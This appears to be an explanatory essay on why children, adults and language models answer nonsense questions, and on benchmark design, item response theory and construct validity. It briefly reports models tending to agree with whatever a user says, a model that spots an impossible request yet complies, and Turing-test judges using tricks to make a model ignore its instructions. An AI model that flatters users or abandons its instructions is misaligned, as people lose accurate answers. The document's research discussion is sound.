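Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve (1980) asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?", and the children tried to answer. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, note that the results suggested children don't ask for clarification or show uncertainty when they hear a nonsense question.

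In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000) asked five- to eight-year-olds sensible and nonsense questions, half of them yes-or-no questions and half open ones. The children tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsense yes-or-no questions but only a small proportion of the open ones. Three weeks later, the same children were nearly always right when asked which questions were sensible and which were silly.

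The children could therefore recognise nonsense, although their answers often did not show it. They may not have noticed it the first time, because asking whether a question is silly suggests that it might be. But they objected to the open questions without any such hint. A yes-or-no question lets a child take part easily without commenting on the question itself.

A child who says "no" may only be denying that jumpers have feelings, but a "yes" is harder to justify. In *From the archive*, Waterman (2024) recalls a consensus that jumpers are angrier.

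Some adults, like many children, will answer a yes-or-no question even when they have no way of knowing the answer. In *Interviewing children and adults*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) told two short stories to 128 children and 23 adults, then asked questions about them. Half of the questions were about details the stories didn't contain. When these questions began with words such as "what" or "who", most people of all ages correctly said that they didn't know. When the questions called for "yes" or "no", most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults gave one of those answers. That fifth is only about five people, so the exact share is uncertain.

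Waterman reports that people were more likely to admit they didn't know something about a staged event if they believed the interviewer hadn't seen it. People may reasonably assume that an interviewer who knows what happened would not ask an unanswerable question. The finding supports a role for Grice's idea in some settings, even though that idea does not explain the Moses illusion.

### The age of the captain

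Around 1980, researchers at a mathematics education institute in Grenoble gave French primary pupils this problem: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? Of 97 pupils aged about seven to nine, 76 worked out an age from the numbers, typically by adding them to get 36.

The pupils presumably did not believe that a captain's age depends on the number of goats on board. The French mathematician Guy Brousseau proposed that teachers and pupils have an unspoken agreement, which he called the *didactic contract*. The teacher sets problems that pupils can solve with what they have learned, and the pupils use the numbers in the problem to produce a solution. A pupil who keeps to this agreement will get nearly every school problem right without checking whether the problem makes sense.

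Pupils can even reason carefully within these limits. The Swiss psychologist Kurt Reusser used a version with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and asked for the shepherd's age. One pupil rejected 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 as too old, then settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The pupil used knowledge of how old shepherds are to choose a calculation rather than to question the problem.

Yoshida, Verschaffel and De Corte (1997) gave Japanese and Belgian pupils problems that need common sense as well as arithmetic. They warned some of the pupils that not every problem has a solution, but this made little difference, which suggests that lack of permission to object is not the only obstacle. Years of solvable exercises seem to build a habit of answering that one warning cannot undo, though a warning might work better on a problem as obviously unsolvable as the captain's age.

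### Which explanations could apply to language models

Partial matching has a counterpart in programs that learn which words go together. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question about which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, but the tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí. A version of GPT-3 made this kind of mistake on 72% of such questions. Anthropic's researchers found features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these could produce the same kind of error, since every name in the question is well known.

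*Deflating Deflationism* makes a similar comparison with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even in a version where the mother died in the crash. Errors like this are weak evidence that models can't reason, since nobody draws that conclusion about people from the Moses illusion.

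The comparison works much less well for Hofstadter's questions. Partial matching predicts that people will overlook a small substitution but catch a large one. Egypt is a poor match for anything that usually crosses a bridge, and fried eggs are a poor match for anything that eats breakfast, but GPT-3 answered these questions. Its error looks more like failing to notice Nixon in place of Noah than failing to notice Moses.

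Grice's account could apply to models without assuming anything about what they expect of a speaker. Most people who write a question mean it seriously, and most published replies treat it that way, so a model trained to predict replies will learn to do the same. Later training on human preferences may strengthen this tendency if the judges like accommodating responses. The account fits cases in which a model identifies a problem and complies anyway, as GLM-5.1 often did with SaliTrap's impossible requests, but not cases in which nothing in the model's activity reflects the problem.

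The didactic contract is the closest parallel, since developers train reasoning models largely on solvable problems and common scoring rules reward guessing. A model that makes up a missing number and calculates with it resembles Reusser's pupil, who looked for a plausible age instead of asking where it could come from. The parallel also suggests that including unsolvable problems in the exercises could help, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with some success.

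### Giving people and models the same test

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. The first is to give the machine human limits, for example by blurring images as human vision does away from the centre of gaze. The second is to give people the machine's limits. An image-recognition program may call a meaningless pattern a penguin because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from the same list, people tended to pick the program's label, although they would never have called the pattern a penguin otherwise. The third is to adapt the task separately for people and machines, since identical instructions do not always test the same ability in both.

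A fair comparison on nonsense questions gives people and models equivalent instructions, the same permission to object and the same consequences for objecting. The 2020 comparison between GPT-3 and people met none of these conditions. Speckmann and Unkelbach's students knew that some questions had no answer, had a button for saying so, and in some groups lost money if they answered wrongly. Lacker's prompt gave GPT-3 five straightforward questions with straightforward answers. A fairer human test would show people this quiz and ask them to write what the answerer will probably say next. Many might write a confident answer to a nonsense question about rainbows, but that wouldn't suggest they had failed to understand it.

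*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) came closer to a fair test. It gave ChatGPT and another model, Vicuna, 54 sentences from a human experiment by Hannon and Daneman, each in three versions. For example, one version asks in which Charles Schulz comic strip Snoopy is a black and white dog, and the other two call him a cat or a mouse. As in the human experiments, the models had to answer the question or say "wrong" if it contained an error, and the instructions included an example of an error. According to Büttner's table, people in the original experiment caught 53–56% of errors close to the truth, like the cat, and 64–68% of more distant ones. A model that caught 60% of the close errors would therefore have done slightly better than people.

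*The Machine's Internal Clock* (August 2026) also gave people and models the same items, though it concerns illusions about how long things take rather than absurd questions. It tested models including GPT-5.5 on 6,684 pairs of written scenarios. People fell for the written illusions in seven of ten conditions, and the human sample was too small to give much confidence about the other three. Testing people is a useful check because researchers might otherwise assume that people do or don't fall for an illusion, and then treat any difference in the model as a defect.

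### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Even given this evidence, GPT-3's worst answers don't look human. Adults miss that Moses was not on the ark, but they seldom accept that someone moved Egypt across a bridge. Even children do better on questions of that kind. Waterman and colleagues asked children open questions such as "What do feet have for breakfast?", which is almost the same as the question about fried eggs that GPT-3 answered without objecting. Children were much more likely to call these open questions silly, or say they didn't understand them, than they were with yes-or-no questions.

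One exception comes from Barton and Sanford (1993), who gave people a short passage and asked where the "surviving dead" should be buried. By Büttner's account, only 23% noticed the problem. Barton and Sanford also asked where to bury the survivors of an accident, and 26–46% of people noticed the problem when it was a plane crash, compared with 73–93% when it was a bicycle crash. Death and burial come to mind much more readily after a plane crash. Adults can thus accept even a contradiction if every word suits the scene. But the words in Hofstadter's questions about Egypt and the eggs do not suit each other in this way.

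People can also usually explain their mistake once someone points it out, and Kamas and colleagues mention participants who noticed what was wrong with a distorted question immediately after answering it. Such a correction is good evidence that the person already had the knowledge. It is weaker evidence for a model, because many models tend to agree with whatever the user says. A tester could allow for this by also objecting to some sound questions. If a model apologises for saying that Noah took two of each animal, which is correct, then its apology over the Moses question does not show that it understood the error.

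### What judges ask in Turing tests

In a Turing test with both a person and a machine, the judge can ask both any question, so even the machine's answer to a strange question can be compared with a person's. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran large Turing tests. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they had each judge chat for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

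In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like a young, introverted person who uses internet slang, but only 36% of the time when it had a more basic prompt. Judges could ask whatever they liked in both cases, so the questions don't explain the difference.

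Lacker advised asking nonsense questions, but most judges usually made small talk about the other party's day, personal details or opinions. They explained their verdicts mainly by style, the flow of the conversation and personality rather than by knowledge or reasoning. Judges who said something strange were among the most accurate, as were those who tried known tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions. This fits Lacker's advice, but the judges who thought of making strange remarks may have been more accurate because they knew more about language models.

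Strange remarks can also help a judge identify the machine without exposing a lack of understanding. A model might patiently explain in full sentences why jumpers cannot be angry, when a student would type "what". The judge could then tell which was the machine, but would learn nothing about whether it understood the question.

*A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* gives an informal example of a better way to test understanding. The writer suspected that a scammer who had texted him was a bot, so he asked, "what food would you use to prop a book open and why?" The scammer replied, "I don't understand what you mean." GPT-3 seemed to do better at first. It often chose a banana, as the writer's partner did, and a banana is long, curved and fairly heavy. But one reason GPT-3 gave was that a banana is "very brown", while a commenter's three-year-old suggested a bowl of muesli "because it's heavy".

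The prompt made a difference here too. When commenters changed it or used a newer version of GPT-3, the model suggested a can of food, in one case giving the reason that a can is stable and won't move while someone is reading. Another commenter pointed out that a model that understands the question and one that mostly guesses can both answer "banana". Asking why gives the judge more evidence, and so would asking whether a peeled banana would still work.

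## From the questions asked to a general claim

The writer who asked GPT-3 which food would prop a book open wanted to judge from one answer how it would handle other questions. People do the same whenever they try out a model before trusting it with real work.

Vafa and colleagues call this step the *human generalization function*. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives the probability that a person would then assign to the model answering the second question correctly. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about whether it knows Japanese literature.

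These expectations affect how well a model does in practice, because people use them to decide what to ask it. A benchmark gives each question a fixed weight, the same for every model. Vafa and colleagues replace it with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions that people choose to give to model f:

score in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x)

A model that answers everything its rival can, and more, can score lower only if the weights depend on the model rather than being fixed. In their example, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first because it is easier.

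Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus. The user finds that A can do only arithmetic and gives it just those 60 questions, and A scores 100%. The user then sees B solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can also do the easier kind, and gives it all 100 questions. B scores 80%.

B gives this user 20 more correct answers than A, along with 20 wrong ones that the user doesn't expect. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the user is better off with A.

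Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show how often people's choice of questions causes a reversal, so the researchers also studied people's expectations.

### A survey of expectations

Each participant in their survey estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. The participant then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for language models.

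People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. A correct answer to a new, open-ended question is usually stronger evidence than a wrong one, but a model can get MMLU's multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

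The researchers then used BERT's estimates in place of people's to compare eight models. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards confidence about questions a model gets right and doubt about questions it gets wrong. Doubt counts for more when the user is more cautious. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure the answer is correct, doubt counts 99 times as much as confidence.

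| | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of all eight models for the least cautious user and the lowest for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that a more capable model does worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

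The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The score in the last column is almost exactly the average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. BERT, used to represent people's judgements, gave about a 62% chance of success to the questions GPT-4 failed and 61% to those Alpaca failed. These estimates come from 500 pairs of questions, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers also divided each score by the highest total the model could have earned, which removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. GPT-4's errors may have been slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but a user would have encountered fewer of them.

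Individual cases show false confidence more clearly. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a puzzle about a football team, then failed a puzzle with nearly the same wording. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

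### Judging a model by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people fill the gaps in their knowledge of a model with what they know about other people. They call this *human projection*, and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty = λ · difficulty for people + (1 − λ) · difficulty for the AI

If λ is 1, a person judges how hard a task is for an AI entirely by how hard it is for people. If λ is 0, human difficulty plays no part.

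To test this, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. The share of people who failed a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would fail it. ChatGPT got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong whether people found them easy or hard.

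Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had done. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem that people find easy, and gained more when it solved one that people find hard.

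Another experiment showed how much this can reduce accuracy. Participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, then learned whether their choice got it right. On easy problems, people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard problems, people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would average 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout.

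After 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for each set. The AI was chosen for both sets by 34% of participants when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 members, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood a question. They compared answers that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones.

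GPT-3's answer about what fried eggs eat for breakfast is also a mistake that no adult would make, which may explain why it impressed so many readers. It is less clear that such a reaction is wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so people who gave up on it because of a strange mistake lost a good tool. But strange mistakes could still be more common in bad chatbots than in good ones, and researchers would have to compare many chatbots to find out.

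How hard people find a question is sometimes a better guide to how well a model will answer it than it was for ChatGPT's mathematics. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions easy for people are also easy for models. But even with the larger models, there was no range of easy questions for which a user could safely leave the answers unchecked.

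People also seem to project human preferences onto models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

### How much one answer reveals

Examiners also have to judge people from a small number of answers. Many of them use *item response theory*, a method from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring mental traits. One common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

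P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Examiners estimate a and b from many people's answers. They can then compare two pupils who answered different questions, because the formula accounts for differences in difficulty.

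The theory also gives the amount of information that an answer provides about ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.045 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

An examiner learns most from questions that a person has an even chance of answering correctly, and little from those far too easy or far too hard. The margin of uncertainty in an estimate of ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to half a unit, the examiner needs total information of 4. That takes 16 questions matched to the person's ability, or about 89 that are three units too easy. Questions that a model is almost certain to fail are just as inefficient.

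These figures are averages over both possible results, and a surprising result can be much more informative than the average. Suppose two pupils have abilities of 0 and 2. The weaker pupil is 6.6 times as likely as the stronger one to fail a question with a difficulty of −2, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail one with a difficulty of 2. Someone who loses confidence in ChatGPT after it fails an easy problem is therefore reasoning as an examiner would about a pupil, but wrongly assumes that the problem is as easy for ChatGPT as it is for people.

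The formula also assumes that a single underlying ability determines how well someone does on all the questions. Model B in the calculus example does not fit this assumption. Multivariable problems are harder for students, so they have a higher b. Any θ that gave B a better than even chance at multivariable problems would also give it a better than even chance at single-variable ones, but B fails all the single-variable problems.

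ChatGPT's results on the school problems don't fit well either. Its success rate hardly changed with how hard the problems were for humans, so *a* would be close to 0. A tester using human difficulties would then learn almost nothing about ChatGPT's ability from each answer. More complicated versions of the theory allow for several abilities, but testers then need enough questions to estimate each one.

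### Questions that reveal a machine

Item response theory can also help estimate traits other than ability, such as whether the respondent is a person or a machine. In 2020, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti called a question *reversible* if its answer could reveal whether a person or a machine wrote it. They expected questions to be reversible if they require understanding meaning and context, such as how many feet fit in a shoe. They classed mathematical, factual and yes-or-no questions as irreversible.

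Two critics replied in 2022 that the difference is one of degree. If a judge initially thinks that a person and a machine are equally likely, the probability that the source is human after an answer A is:

P(human | A) = P(A | human) ÷ [P(A | human) + P(A | machine)]

A question is informative to the extent that people and machines tend to answer it differently, so even a yes-or-no question can reveal a machine. The critics gave the example of the painter Salvador Dalí, whose answers on a 1957 television show prompted a panellist to ask whether he was a human being. The panellists were blindfolded and had to guess his occupation. Dalí had said yes to a series of questions, including whether he was a performer, could be considered a leading man, and had anything to do with sports.

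Correct answers can also reveal that a source is a machine. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions about very obscure facts and people can answer 5%. After one correct answer, the chance that the source is human falls from 50% to about 5%. The critics therefore expected better models to be easier to identify with trivia questions than with nonsense questions, unless developers deliberately limited the knowledge the models displayed.

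The shoe question shows how much a model's output depends on the prompt. Given the question alone, GPT-3 produced irrelevant text. When the critics added a prompt that encouraged it to answer, "one" became the most probable reply.

### Rating questions by what they demand

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of a question from the results of those who have tried it. The estimates can change when testers add new models, and the usual versions can't predict how a model will do on a question outside the original set. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead rate questions by what answering them requires.

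They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and recognising what one does not know. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. If a question needs level 4 in logical reasoning and a model's ability on that scale is 2, the model will probably fail, and the ratings suggest that weak logical reasoning is the reason.

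The choice of questions helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. A reasoning model with 14 billion weights, based on DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On the olympiad problems in OlymMATH, it scored 61.8% on the easier part and 13.3% on the harder part. Its ability levels in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, respectively, while the harder olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. A researcher could therefore report that the model reasons well or hardly at all, depending on whether they used only GSM8K or only the hardest problems.

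The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of questions that require less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but also require knowledge of natural and applied science. A low score on a "reasoning" test can therefore come from a lack of knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict success on new questions. They trained a simple program to estimate the probability that a particular model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's ratings. They then measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a question that the model got right than to one it got wrong.

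| New questions came from | Program using the ratings | Model's average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in training | 84% | 50% |
| Tasks left out of training | 81% | 50% |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 75% | 50% |

An average score does no better than chance here because it gives every question the same probability. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar tasks but got only 79% on new ones. We can therefore use the ratings to generalise from some questions to others moderately well, but less reliably the more the new questions differ from the old ones.

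The first version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), argues that abilities measured in this way do not depend on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 62% on a set of about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its ability was measured at 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level of difficulty would stay the same and its measured ability would still be 4.3.

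The paper's comparison of this to adversarial testing is only partly right. Adding questions with high ratings will not change the estimate of a model's ability. But an adversarial tester can also choose, among questions with the same rating, the ones that a particular model fails. If a tester kept only the questions Llama failed, its success rate would be zero at every rating. The car-wash question would probably get low ratings for reasoning and knowledge, yet many models failed it. The estimates therefore depend on how testers choose questions within each rating.

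Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their set contains few good questions at level 5 or above and covers only text. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Construct validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a spelling test that a teacher reads aloud in a noisy room partly measures hearing. A pupil might get a low mark because they spell badly or because they couldn't hear the words.

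Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check for two such problems. They called a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its questions required a fairly high level of that ability on average and the level varied enough between questions. They called it *specific* if its questions required, on average, little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

One set of civil service exam questions, for example, is supposed to test logical reasoning. It met the standard of sensitivity for knowledge of applied and social science, but not for logical reasoning. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to the ability to find the relevant details in a text.

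The researchers' thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and their standard for specificity may be too strict. It is hard to write a difficult legal question that doesn't also require careful reading. A test that measures more than one ability can still be useful, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that a particular ability is missing.

Problems of this kind are common. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how test-makers defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. These weaknesses undermined the claims people based on the results.

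Sets of nonsense questions can have the same problem. GPT-3's answers to Hofstadter's nine questions depended on the prompt as well as on whether it had the concepts. To help separate these two influences, he could have asked ordinary questions about the same concepts, such as whether an egg can eat.

### Four claims and the questions they need

People often use test results to claim that a model can do something, usually does it, cannot do it, or understands it. These claims need different evidence.

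To show that a model *can* do something, a tester may choose prompts and questions that suit it. The questions should be new and hard to guess, and the prompt must not give away the answer. The tester should also report the number of attempts, because a model without the ability that has a 1% chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200. The questions have to cover the whole range of the claim. If a model correctly adds many pairs of two-digit numbers, it can add two-digit numbers, but it may still fail with longer ones.

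To show what a model *usually* does, a tester needs a random sample of the questions that people will ask it, with the prompts and settings they will use. If the model gets 90 of 100 such questions right, its true success rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The sample should come from people who use that model, because users choose questions partly based on what they think it can do. A sample from users of an older model may leave out the harder questions that people will ask the new one.

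The tester should also repeat the test. *Beyond accuracy* describes tests of 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, with each model run three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task, but failed entirely on at least one run. Someone who ran the test only once could have ranked these models among the best. The paper also cites a comparison of leading models in which 83% of single runs ordered at least one pair differently from the majority result of three runs.

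A claim that a model *cannot* do something needs the widest search. The tester has to check that the questions are sound, then try different prompts, give the model enough room to reason, and let it use any tools the claim allows. If a model fails 100 independent attempts with one prompt, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%, but it might be much higher with another. The claim should also name the model, as Bowman recommends.

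*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* shows how changing a test can change the result. Researchers returned to an adversarial test of reading comprehension on which people had done fairly well, and found that people did well only when they could look back at the statements while answering. When the researchers made rereading harder, people did worse than a range of models. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 got every question right, as did the much older Llama-2-70b when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong answers.

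To support a claim that a model understands something, a tester needs questions that the model could not answer correctly by a simpler method. For example, a model that doesn't understand what eggs are could still correctly reject the question of what an egg eats for breakfast, if it rejects every question that combines words in an unusual way. The tester could therefore also ask whether an egg would survive being posted in a shoe, which is just as unusual a question but has a sensible answer.

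The tester could then change details to see whether the answers change when they should. An egg that has hatched can eat breakfast, in a sense, but an egg painted blue still cannot. The model should also be able to explain the difference. Doing well on many such questions, written before anyone tried them on a model, is good evidence that it understands what eggs are. A claim that it understands language in general would need similar evidence from questions about many unrelated subjects, because a model that understands eggs may still fail to understand bridges.
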